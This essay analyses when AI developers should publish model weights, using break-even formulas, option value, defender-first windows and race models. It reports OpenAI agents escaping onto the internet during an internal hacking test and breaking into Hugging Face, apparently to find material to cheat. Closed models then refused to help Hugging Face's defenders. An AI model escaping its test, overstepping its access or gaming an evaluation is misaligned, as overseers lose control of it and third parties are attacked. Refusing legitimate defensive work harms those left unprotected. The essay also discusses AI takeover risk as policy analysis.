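Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a *defender-first window*, a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the preview to selected organisations for defensive work. This was stricter than keeping the weights private, since most customers could not use the model at all. Amodei later said the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

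Mozilla used the time well. Its post *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of the model. An earlier collaboration with Anthropic, using Opus 4.6, led to 22 fixes. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April as a whole, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate.

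Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the change both to more capable models and to much better techniques for using them. Mozilla is also close to the ideal recipient of early access, because it has a skilled security team and controls the code. Firefox users benefited even if they had never used the model. But a hospital with old equipment and custom software gets little from other people's early access. Even when a supplier fixes a flaw, someone at the hospital has to install the fix.

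The length of the delay depended on what kind of access outsiders wanted. GPT-5.5 was on sale within weeks, with safeguards. People who wanted a comparable ability to write exploits without effective safeguards had to wait until August for the weights of GLM-5.3, about four months after Anthropic's restricted release and six months after February. A cheaper version, GLM-5.3-flash, followed in September. In *a year to fix security*, jyn took that release as a sign that Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for defenders were running out of time. jyn argues that frontier models can find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that the remaining difficulty is getting the fixes installed.

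Four months were enough to make Firefox safer but not to find all its flaws. In autumn, Epoch AI could still use GLM-5.3 to turn fixes for newly discovered flaws into attacks on users who didn't yet have the fixes. If programmers keep adding flaws, defenders need early access to every new generation of models, not just one.

### The defenders who were not on the list

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open models. They were apparently looking for material to help them cheat. Keeping the models closed didn't prevent the attack, since it began inside the company that held the weights.

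Hugging Face's security staff asked closed frontier models for help, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT. They then used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, which The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies as GLM-5.2. OpenAI confirmed, in an account quoted by GRC, that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity and was already reconstructing it with open models when OpenAI got in touch.

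Supporters of open weights have emphasised this episode, and it does show a weakness of restricted access. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* notes that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models. Whoever draws up the list can't know who will be attacked next, and a defender already under attack has no time to apply.

But GLM-5.2 was at least four months behind the closed frontier. For this job, Hugging Face needed a competent model that wouldn't refuse, not the best one. Its experience is good evidence for having open models somewhat behind the frontier, but weaker evidence for publishing frontier models. Closed developers could also solve part of the problem by vetting defenders in advance or setting up an emergency line.

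### Does broad access favour defenders?

The open-weights letter of July 2026 claims that broad access helps defenders. Amodei replied that the opposite seems at least as likely. For software, the answer appears to have changed during 2026.

Early in the year the letter's claim would have looked strong. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to get Opus 4.6 to turn Firefox flaws into attacks. Two succeeded, and only in a test environment without some of a real browser's defences. Finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it, so openly releasing such a model would have helped defenders more than attackers. By October, GLM-5.3 was producing working attacks on Firefox from published fixes for about $1,000 each. The tasks differ, because a fix gives the attacker a large hint, but the defenders' cost advantage was clearly much smaller.

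In the Vals tests, an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. At those prices, small companies can afford to test their own networks, but criminals can also afford to try many more victims. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That shows the model was misused, but not how many of those attacks would have failed without it.

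Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can be used to stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is right about defenders like Mozilla, which can repair a flaw once for all its users, and Papadatos is right about the organisations that have to install the repairs. With the October flaws in PHP, for example, attackers still found servers that nobody had updated.

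On balance, the letter's claim is sound for models that attackers can already match, because defenders gain something and attackers gain little. The claim is much weaker for a model that is clearly better at attacking than any public model. In that case, Mozilla's experience supports giving defenders the model first, provided they can finish the important repairs before the public gets it.

### Biology

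Amodei rests his case mainly on biology, where he fears that defence would be much slower than attack. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Scientists designed those vaccines quickly, but testing, manufacture and distribution took far longer, and no AI model can do that work by itself.

We have no direct evidence of how attackers and defenders would compare in such a contest, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit even for the first steps of an attack. Amodei's claim that defence is slow is better supported than his claim that attack is fast, because nobody can deliver a vaccine to millions of people overnight the way a software company can send a fix to millions of machines.

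The length of the lag in biology is also unclear. AISI's estimate doesn't apply, and in OpenAI's 2025 tests of practical laboratory knowledge, Chinese open models were almost level with OpenAI's best closed model. The lag may be longer for abilities that written tests don't measure, such as helping an expert team make a new weapon.

Suppose withholding a model buys six months. That is enough time to patch a browser, but hardly enough to develop a vaccine and vaccinate a country. It might be enough for smaller steps, such as getting more DNA manufacturers to check their orders for dangerous sequences. Keeping a dangerous model closed would still spare the world six months of risk. But if defence takes three years, one laboratory acting alone can't hold the capability back long enough, and closure would work only if other developers also withheld their models.

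## How should the expected length of the period enter the decision?

Whether a developer should publish a finished model's weights depends on the model's marginal risk, both now and after people retrain it or connect it to better tools. Whether AI becomes dangerous in 2028 or in 2045 barely affects the decision. A long development period doesn't make it safe to publish a model that can help someone attack a hospital today, nor does a short period make a model dangerous if it can't do this and nobody could easily train it to.

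Later years matter a little even for a single release, because retraining methods will improve. But attackers in 2030 would normally prefer a newer open model to one from 2026. The old weights are mainly a worry if developers close every later model, which would leave the last open one as attackers' best starting point.

Unlike a decision about a single release, a company's promise to publish each new frontier model covers models that nobody has built yet. We have to judge that promise by how much good it will do over the coming years and how likely the company is to publish a model it should have kept closed. The argument that AI is still at an early stage applies to this kind of policy. Someone who uses it to defend a particular release is in effect claiming that the model is harmless, which tests can check more directly than any forecast can.

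The length of the period matters for the policy only because developers might fail to stop at the right model.

### A break-even length

A simple calculation shows how the length and the chance of failure combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates.

Suppose openness brings a benefit *b* each year compared with closure. Let *h* be the *hazard rate*, the chance per year that AI crosses the danger threshold, given that it hasn't yet. Gan (2026) uses hazard rates for AI catastrophes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and notes that 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year. If *h* never changes, the average wait until AI crosses the threshold is 1/*h* years, or ten years when *h* is 0.1.

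Developers usually stop publishing when the danger arrives, and the policy ends without further gain or loss. But with probability *p* they fail to stop in time, and the release causes an added loss *L*. A discount rate *r* makes later gains and losses count for less.

In every year before the danger arrives, openness earns *b* and carries an expected loss of *pLh*. The net gain is *b* − *pLh* a year. This stream lasts until the danger comes, and later years count for less, so we multiply it by 1/(*r* + *h*):

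net value of openness = (*b* − *pLh*) / (*r* + *h*)

The bottom of the fraction is always positive, so openness wins when *b* is larger than *pLh*. We can write the same condition in terms of the expected length:

1/*h* > *pL*/*b*

If *b* = 1 and *L* = 100, one failure does as much harm as a hundred years of openness do good. With a 10% chance of failure, the expected period has to be longer than 10 years for openness to be the better choice. With a 2% chance, it only has to be longer than 2 years. Making failure five times less likely therefore helps the case for openness as much as making the period five times longer, and developers probably have more control over the chance of failure.

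Two people can therefore disagree about openness for reasons that have little to do with timelines. Someone who expects the period to last 15 years but puts the chance of failure at 20% should oppose the policy, because at that risk it needs 20 years to break even, while someone who expects only 5 years but puts the chance at 2% should support it.

Nobody has measured *p* or *L*, and *L* depends heavily on the kind of danger. Nagle and Yue's upper estimate of what users of open models would lose by switching to closed ones is close to $1 billion a year. If openness is worth $1 billion a year, an *L* of 100 is a loss of $100 billion. An engineered pandemic could cost far more. If it cost $10 trillion, a ten-year period would justify openness only if the chance of failure were below one in a thousand. The true benefit of openness is probably much higher than $1 billion a year, since their figure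 leaves out research and private use, but a tenfold increase would raise the tolerable chance only to one in a hundred. A long period alone is therefore unlikely to reassure someone concerned about pandemics.

Both *b* and *L* are differences between openness and closure, so a short lag between closed and open models shrinks both. The rule depends on their ratio, so a short lag doesn't by itself favour openness or closure.

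The formula treats danger as a one-time event. In modelling the loss of human control over AI, Gan separates *state hazard*, which accumulates for as long as a model is in use, from *step hazard*, which comes from advancing to a stronger model. The distinction is also useful for open weights. A published model that helps a few fraudsters every month creates a state hazard, which we can subtract from *b*, except that the fraud will continue after the policy ends. Crossing the danger threshold is a step, and the expected loss from it is the same whether AI gets there in five years or twenty. A longer period strengthens the case for openness because it adds years of benefit without increasing that loss. But each capability has its own threshold, which adds another chance of failing to stop publishing.

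### Why the average date can mislead

The formula assumes that danger is equally likely every year, which forecasters rarely believe. Two forecasts with the same average can justify different decisions.

Suppose the discount rate is 5% and one forecaster is certain that danger will arrive in 17.4 years. Another thinks there is a 30% chance it will arrive in 2 years and a 70% chance it will arrive in 24, which also averages 17.4. A third thinks the danger is equally likely every year, with the same average. For each forecaster, we can calculate the highest *pL*/*b* at which openness still breaks even.

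| When danger arrives | Present value of openness, in years of benefit | Present weight of a later loss | Highest tolerable *pL*/*b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In exactly 17.4 years | 11.6 | 0.42 | 27.7 |
| 30% chance of 2 years, 70% chance of 24 | 10.4 | 0.48 | 21.5 |
| Equal chance every year, averaging 17.4 | 9.3 | 0.53 | 17.4 |

With *L* at 100, the forecaster who is certain of the date can accept a 27.7% chance of failure, while the one who sees two possible dates can accept only 21.5%. The second figure is lower because an early date cuts off years of benefit that count nearly in full and brings the loss forward, while a late date adds only years that count for little today.

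This difference comes entirely from discounting. Without it, all three would tolerate 17.4. Someone who discounts money but not lost lives would tolerate much less, namely the number of years in the second column.

Uncertainty can weaken the case for openness more than this, because an early date leaves little time to prepare and so probably makes failure more likely. Suppose the chance of failure is 40% if danger comes in 2 years and 5% if it comes in 24. Openness is then the worse choice, with an expected loss worth 11.9 years of benefit today and an expected gain worth only 10.4. Anyone who worked with averages would still choose openness, since the average chance of failure is 15.5%, below the tolerable 21.5%. The average is misleading because failures are concentrated in the early case, where losses are barely discounted.

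In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should use the whole range of plausible dates for AI that transforms the world, though he isn't discussing open weights in particular. He points out that in Daniel Kokotajlo's well-known forecast, 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts, but the chance of this happening by then is only 27%. Anyone who planned only for 2028 would therefore probably be planning for the wrong year.

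Ord warns against treating uncertainty as permission to pick whichever plausible date one likes. His example is a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that possible. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, lists carrying on as usual because "we don't know" as a mistake. This is a fair criticism of a company that publishes everything because the danger might be far away, and it applies equally to a company that has always kept its models closed and cites the same uncertainty as a reason never to review that decision.

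A policy also doesn't have to last for the whole period. If a developer can change it every year, the chance that danger arrives in the coming year matters most. With *pL*/*b* at 10, continuing to publish is worthwhile as long as that chance stays below about 10%, however far away the average date is. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If that were also the chance of crossing the danger threshold, spread evenly over the five years, it would be about 4.5% a year, well below the 10% limit. For cyberattack, the yearly chance is surely much higher, because models can already find and exploit serious flaws.

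### Waiting in order to learn

Supporters of closure often appeal to option value, an idea from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict an activity even if nobody is particularly risk-averse. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) describes the earlier paper's example, in which the authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it now, they can still log it when they know more about its value, but if they log it now, that knowledge will come too late to be useful.

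Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains option value using two periods. Someone who waits can choose the better course after learning the facts, while someone who commits today has to choose the course that looks better on average. Option value is the difference between the expected results of these two choices.

Suppose a single model has a 90% chance of being harmless, and a year of testing will show whether it is. Publishing it brings a benefit of 1 in the first year and 9 over all later years. If it turns out to be dangerous, the later benefit disappears and publishing it causes a loss of 50.

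- **Publish now:** 1 + (0.9 × 9) − (0.1 × 50) = 4.1
- **Wait, then publish if it is harmless:** 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

Publishing now is better than never publishing, since 4.1 is more than zero, but waiting is better still. The information gained by waiting prevents an expected loss of 5, while the delay reduces the value by 1.

If the developer leaves the model on a server for a year and learns nothing, publishing it afterwards is worth only 3.1, so the year is wasted. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. In our example, even fairly poor tests would make up for the delay. If they never flagged a harmless model as dangerous, they would need to catch only one dangerous model in five.

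The condition about learning distinguishes uncertainty about a particular model from uncertainty about when AI will become dangerous, which people in this debate often confuse. Tests can reveal a good deal about a model in weeks or months, so option value is a strong reason to delay its release until they are done. It is a weak reason to keep models closed until we know when AI will become dangerous, because we may never know that in advance. Ord thinks the uncertainty about dates is unlikely to go away until the events are upon us. A developer who waits for forecasters to agree could wait for the whole development period.

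How a developer uses the delay also matters. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies that adopt AI, distinguishes waiting from running a pilot. A pilot costs something, but the company learns about its own situation and can still decide later whether to make the larger commitment. The nearest equivalent for an open-weight release is to try to misuse the model before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes and testing what it could then do.

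### Losses on both sides

One objection is that closure also does permanent damage. Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction, and that serious irreversible losses may "lie on all sides" of a decision. For example, cutting the use of fossil fuels can lead a country to build nuclear plants, which carry their own lasting risks. The OECD makes a similar point about investments such as fishing fleets, which their owners can't easily convert to another use.

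Lost research is the clearest example of an irreversible loss for AI, and Williams's study of genes suggests that nobody makes up for it later. But the formula already includes this loss in *b*, and the two-period example includes it as the 1 that the developer gives up by waiting, so we shouldn't count it again for being irreversible.

The risk of entrenched power is harder to dismiss. If a few companies control the best models for long enough, they may gain so much money and political influence that nobody can later force them to share. They would still have the option to open their models, but no reason to use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a similar caution from the business literature, that an option is real only if its holder has a credible right to act and will face a meaningful decision later.

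Suppose each year of closure carries a 1% chance of permanently entrenching a few firms, and that this would be as bad as the loss of 100 from a failed release. The yearly benefit of openness, *b*, then rises from 1 to 2. With a 10% chance of failure, the break-even length falls from 10 years to 5. So the risk of entrenchment can matter as much as all the ordinary benefits of openness, even if entrenchment is unlikely in any one year.

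The danger of entrenchment supports publishing frontier weights only to the extent that slightly older open models wouldn't prevent it. Open models a few months behind the frontier probably remove a good part of that danger, though less of it if the leaders' advantage grows quickly.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, sensibly points out that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay sometimes means missing an opportunity. A model that could help defenders is worth most to them before attackers have something equally good. If a laboratory keeps testing such a model until a rival publishes an equivalent, it can still publish, but it has missed the time when publishing would have helped defenders most.

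### Who gets delayed?

The calculations so far assume that a closed model is equally out of reach for everyone who might misuse it. The preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops this assumption. It starts with a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence, so the length of the development period doesn't enter the analysis. The analysis depends instead on how long each group would need to get a substitute by theft, distillation, buying access through an intermediary or downloading a rival's model.

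There are three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute if they can't have the original. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread over many organisations, and some of them have no better access to substitutes than the opportunists do. Commey compares four policies for the laboratory:

- **Controlled access:** the model stays on the provider's servers or behind some other gate.
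- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model first, and the public gets it later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the laboratory publishes the weights at once, with default refusals that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the laboratory publishes at once with few such safeguards.

Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate. The starting values are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries (an average wait of 1.05 years) and 0.70 a year for defenders (1.43 years). After one year of closure, an adversary has a 61% chance of having found a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing at the start would have raised both chances to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers would gain the most, because they would otherwise have had little chance of finding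 a substitute. Commey therefore doesn't treat the fact that adversaries are quicker than defenders as enough to show that release is better.

The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less publication adds to what they can do. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey proves that there is at most one rate at which the answer changes. Below it, controlled access is better, and above it, open release is:

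threshold rate = *ρθ* / (1 − *θ*)

Here *ρ* is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35. If adversaries had no substitute and never would, publication would allow them to do some harm, and its other effects, such as help for defenders minus opportunistic misuse, might offset part of it. *θ* is the share of that harm that is not offset.

If the other effects make up for half of the harm, *θ* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.35 a year. Release is then better if adversaries would find a substitute within about three years on average. If the other effects make up for only a quarter of the harm, the threshold is 1.05 a year, and release is better only if adversaries would find a substitute within about eleven months on average. There may also be no threshold, because if opportunistic misuse is bad enough, controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes,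 and if the other benefits are large enough, release is better even if adversaries would never find one.

#### How the four policies rank

For the full comparison, Commey used a more complicated measure of harm, in which a large advantage for attackers does disproportionate damage. Welfare is measured in arbitrary units, and higher is better. Commey also ran the comparison under 2,048 combinations of assumptions and counted how often each policy came out best.

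| Policy | Welfare with the starting values | Share of the 2,048 settings it wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The defender-first window wins narrowly with the starting values. Commey limited the window to two years, and the best length came out close to that limit, so it isn't a recommendation. It is longer than the average adversary's wait for a substitute because delay also holds back opportunistic attackers.

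Commey says repeatedly that the inputs are illustrative assumptions. The last column shows the share of Commey's chosen input combinations in which each policy wins, so the 43.6% for safeguarded release is not the probability that it is the right policy. These shares depend heavily on which combinations are examined. Controlled access won 7.7% of them when Commey narrowed the input ranges and 32.3% when Commey widened them, almost as many as safeguarded open weights (33.4%).

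The speed at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes affects how often controlled access wins, but opportunistic misuse and the ordinary benefits of openness affect it more. Controlled access wins in 25.3% of settings in the quarter with the slowest adversaries and 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. Its share rises from 2.5% in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most, and it falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the ordinary benefits of openness go from small to large.

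Several of the assumptions probably make safeguarded release look too good. In the starting values, default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That may be right for people who would have to remove the refusals themselves, but once one person publishes an altered model, as people often have, others can use it. Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. In 2026 the main substitutes were Chinese open models, which adversaries and defenders could download on the same day. If both sides usually get substitutes this way, adversaries have a smaller head start than Commey's rates imply, and keeping models closed does less of the damage Commey worries about.

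The discount rate of 35% is also very high. At that rate, harm ten years away counts only 3% as much as the same harm today. Commey partly corrects for this by giving open release an immediate penalty for being permanent, but the size of that penalty is another assumption. The discount rate is the same in all 2,048 settings, so comparing them can't show how much it matters.

The approach is still useful because it relies on facts that people could find out. We may never know in advance when AI will cross the danger threshold, but a laboratory can estimate how soon criminals will have an equivalent of a particular model. The measured lag between open and closed models is a rough starting point for that estimate. Commey warns against treating the lag as the answer, because an attacker can get a substitute before anyone publishes one, or download a model and be unable to run it.

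#### Will the window be long enough?

A defender-first window gives defenders a real head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate *μ*, adversaries find substitutes at a rate *λ*, and the window lasts *τ* years, then

chance of a head start = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The fraction is the chance that defenders win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets lowers that chance to account for the window closing. Commey's starting value for *μ* is 2.5, so selected defenders need about five months on average. With a window of half a year, they succeed about 60% of the time if *λ* is 0.95. If *λ* is 3, adversaries need only four months on average, and the defenders' chance falls to 43%.

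Making the window longer helps little against fast adversaries. With *λ* at 3, even a window that never closed would raise the chance only from 43% to 45%, because the adversaries have usually found another route by then. Speeding up the defenders' work helps much more. The table uses the same formula and a window of half a year.

| Average time defenders need | Adversaries need about a year (*λ* = 0.95) | Adversaries need four months (*λ* = 3) |
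| --- | --- | --- |
| About 2.4 months (*μ* = 5) | 80% | 61% |
| About 5 months (*μ* = 2.5) | 60% | 43% |
| 2 years (*μ* = 0.5) | 18% | 12% |

Gan similarly concludes that slowing AI development as a whole is valuable only to the extent that safety research uses the extra time to reduce risk. In his scenario, which relies on other people's guesses about AI risk, a laboratory has to make its final model about 57 times less dangerous to stay under a fixed limit. This takes at least 17 months if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research. If that research is only 57% as productive as he assumes, it takes 30 months, all the time the scenario allows.

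A few months may be enough for a company like Mozilla. A hospital that takes two years to replace vulnerable equipment (the bottom row of the table) has a 12% chance of being ready before adversaries who need four months, and a longer window could not raise that above 14%.

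## Could a short period favour opening, or a long one closing?

Under the break-even rule, a long development period favours publishing weights and a short one favours withholding them. Yet some people who expect a short period want more openness, because they fear it will end in something worse than misuse. And a long run of open releases may make it harder to stop publishing weights when that becomes important.

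### Accepting deaths now to reduce a larger risk

In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher, then asked how bad it would be if open-weight models reached that level. His argument goes like this:

1. Such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, meaning on average across everything that might happen. Most years would probably see no large attack.
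2. AI systems that can do all human intellectual work will bring a far larger risk, above all that people lose control of them.
3. Open weights reduce that later risk, because outsiders can use them for safety research and because the public learns what AI can do.
4. The reduction is worth more than the deaths.

For the first step, he compares a world with such open models to one where only closed models have the ability and their safeguards work well. Covid killed around 30 million people, and he thinks the open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Covid-sized pandemics alone would account for 100,000 only if the increase were about 0.33 points, so part of his figure presumably comes from deadlier attacks. He calls the estimate very uncertain. It depends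 on how many people with at least a little competence want to commit such an attack, and one well-publicised attempt could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do.

Greenblatt would call the open release of these models a mistake if nothing else were at stake. Valuing each death at $1 million to $10 million puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open release would have to raise GDP by 0.1% to 1% more than selling the same model closed, and he doubts it would.

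He reaches the opposite answer because he thinks the later risk is enormous. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of people who die from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%, or 1.6 billion of the eight billion people alive. If three years pass between the first such open model and the larger danger, open weights would cause 300,000 deaths, and would only have to reduce the later toll by about one part in 5,000 to prevent as many. If twenty years pass, they would cause two million deaths, and the reduction would have to be about one part in 800. The argument for open weights is therefore stronger if the period is short, although a short period also leaves less time for the safety research to reduce the risk.

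The third step is the weakest. If open weights raised the later risk by one part in 5,000, they would be harmful on both counts, and nobody can measure an effect that small, whether it raises or lowers the risk. Greenblatt himself mentions that outsiders could use open models to advance AI's general abilities, which he thinks is probably bad. One reader objected that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, releasing only smaller models could provide most of the safety benefit, and those models would become useful to a bioterrorist somewhat later. The best reply is that some behaviour, such as recognising that they are being tested, appears only in very capable models. But closed developers could let researchers study those models on the developers' own machines, and Greenblatt agrees that this would make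 open weights much less valuable.

He wouldn't campaign for release, because many people would die, the benefit is doubtful, and he thinks other causes are a better use of effort. He'd also consider it aggressive for a company to make this choice for everybody. But he advises people who mainly fear losing control of AI not to campaign against release at this level either, because open models are popular and they would lose political support by fighting them.

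Greenblatt tolerates open models only until models can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps with 1.5 times faster progress in algorithms, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Closed models have probably passed the first threshold. TheZvi reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September 2026, and METR's central estimates imply that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. Neither figure measures exactly what Greenblatt had in mind, but his argument had probably stopped applying to the best closed models little more than a year after he wrote. If open models follow by about six months, it may stop applying to them in the first half of 2027.

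### Does openness change the date?

Publishing weights could bring dangerous AI sooner, because outsiders improve the model, leading laboratories adopt their improvements, and profitable uses attract more investment. The image generator Stable Diffusion is a common example. It was never the most capable model of its kind, but after its release outsiders developed many techniques for controlling its pictures and merging models.

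Open weights probably do affect how fast the frontier advances, but only slightly. Weights disclose little about how a developer trained a model, and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic took place inside a closed company.

The answer may depend on whether developers choose openness or the law requires it, a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he mostly means publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, so his analysis applies more directly to methods than to weights. If one laboratory opens its research voluntarily, other firms can still hope to profit from theirs, and progress probably speeds up. A law requiring every firm to be open would make it harder for all of them to profit from new ideas, so they may invest less. It would also reduce duplicated work and legal costs, and Bostrom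 can't tell which effect would be larger.

In *An open letter to Dario*, the programmer Jake Gold (2026) relies on the first effect. On 12 September, the day Amodei called for slower frontier development, Gold asked him to support a different law, under which any model a company offers to the public would have to be open-weight. Anthropic would have to publish the weights of Fable, and OpenAI those of Astra, on the day of release. Models used only internally would be exempt. Gold prefers this to requiring outside evaluators or limiting computing power because he thinks the big laboratories would help write the rules for those measures and could afford the lawyers to comply with them.

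Gold says his law would slow the frontier but doesn't explain how. Presumably the laboratories would lose the profits that pay for their next models. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) includes the same mechanism, but as an assumption rather than a finding. In its model, a developer gives up part of its revenue as it becomes more open and gets indirect benefits, such as a better reputation, in return.

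Some evidence suggests that the loss would be large. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, says in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. A laboratory that had to match the 84% discount Nagle and Yue found for open models would collect $16 for every $100 its customers pay now, and would have to pay for computing power out of that. The fall might be smaller for very large models, since Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8.

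Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes that open weights destroy the investment needed to reach the frontier. It argues that free substitutes pose little threat if customers keep paying for the best capabilities. This is a good answer as long as the free models are somewhat worse, but under Gold's law the free model would be the best one available.

The law's exemption for internal models is a bigger problem. A laboratory could keep its best model to itself, use it for research, and live on investors' money. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were behind Anthropic's acceleration, and that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. A law that made every release expensive would give companies a reason to release and disclose less. They might also sell to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and claim that they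 were not offering the model to the public. Gold says his law contains nothing to dodge, but he seems to have overlooked this.

He could reply that investors pay for internal research only because they expect sales later. This is probably right over several years, but lost revenue takes time to reduce research budgets, especially at companies that have just raised a lot of money. His law would therefore slow AI less if the period is short, when a slowdown would matter more. It would also require OpenAI either to publish Astra's full ability to attack computers or to not offer that model to the public.

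### A tighter race near the end

Bostrom cares more about how close AI developers are to one another than about how fast they all progress. He expects almost any kind of openness to do good in the short term, because it lets more people use existing techniques. In the long term, he judges openness by its effect on two problems. The *control problem* is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the *political problem* is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good.

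If every team has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so the leader's advantage shrinks. Bostrom imagines a team that has finished a very capable system but needs another six months to make it safe. It can take those months if it has a long lead, but in a close race a less careful competitor would overtake it. The same applies if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more teams near the front, the more likely one is to go ahead without the precautions.

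Open models are only a few months behind, so a laboratory that paused for six months could lose its lead even if it published nothing. If it published its weights, rivals could start building on its model on the first day of the pause.

Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. Outsiders may notice dangers that a team has convinced itself don't exist, because it's easier to fool yourself about a system's safety than about its abilities. And teams that expect to share in the winner's gains have less reason to skimp on safety. He therefore favours openness about safety methods and an organisation's goals, which the organisation can share without releasing its weights.

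Bostrom's advice on timing resembles Sutskever's. If advanced AI is far off, whatever a team publishes today would have spread by the end anyway, so early openness does little to make the final race closer. A team could start open and close later. But Bostrom points out that a team that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share advanced AI, so this plan would do very little for people who support early openness because they fear a monopoly at the end.

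#### When would a competitor choose to open?

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model the choice mathematically. Each team wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind. A team that opens its model gains *δ* from outside contributions and a better reputation, but each rival also gains something, Δ, from seeing the model. If *d* is the position each rival would have without this, and everyone else stays closed, the team should open when

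*δ* > max(*d* + Δ) − max(*d*)

The right-hand side is the improvement in the best rival's position. The best rival can be a different team after the release than before it.

Suppose three laboratories stand at 100, 90 and 60 points, and any of them that opens its model gains 5 points from the community. If the laboratory at 60 opens, it rises to 65, while the leader learns little from its model and rises only to 101. The gap between them shrinks from 40 to 36, so the laboratory at 60 should open. If the leader opens, it rises to 105, but the laboratory at 90 might gain 12 points and reach 102. The leader should stay closed, because opening would cut its lead from 10 to 3.

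This fits much of what has happened. Chinese companies that trail the frontier publish their best AI models, while the American leaders don't. But we can't use the model to determine whether openness speeds up AI, because one of its assumptions is that every release adds to progress. It also leaves out safety, revenue and the length of the race.

Releasing a model also shows rivals how capable its developer is. In an earlier model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such knowledge made the race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that this holds only when winning is highly decisive, meaning that the winner gets far more than everyone else. Teams may cut corners on safety if they learn they are close, or relax if they learn they are far apart. If self-improving AI is near, many people would expect winning to be decisive enough for this knowledge to do harm.

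In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia. It presents a model in which competing firms can slow down together if they have enough trust and transparency. An inspector could provide much of that transparency without any firm publishing its weights.

### Who holds the strongest model at the end?

People who fear concentrated power often see a short period as a reason to open. In its strongest version, their argument is:

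1. AI will soon be able to do most of the work of AI research.
2. A company or government that alone holds the strongest models at that point can use them to pull further ahead.
3. Its lead may become permanent, because nobody else will have the means to challenge it.
4. If the weights are public, nobody holds the strongest models alone.
5. Courts, legislatures and competitors can't adjust within a few years, so the weights have to be public before then.

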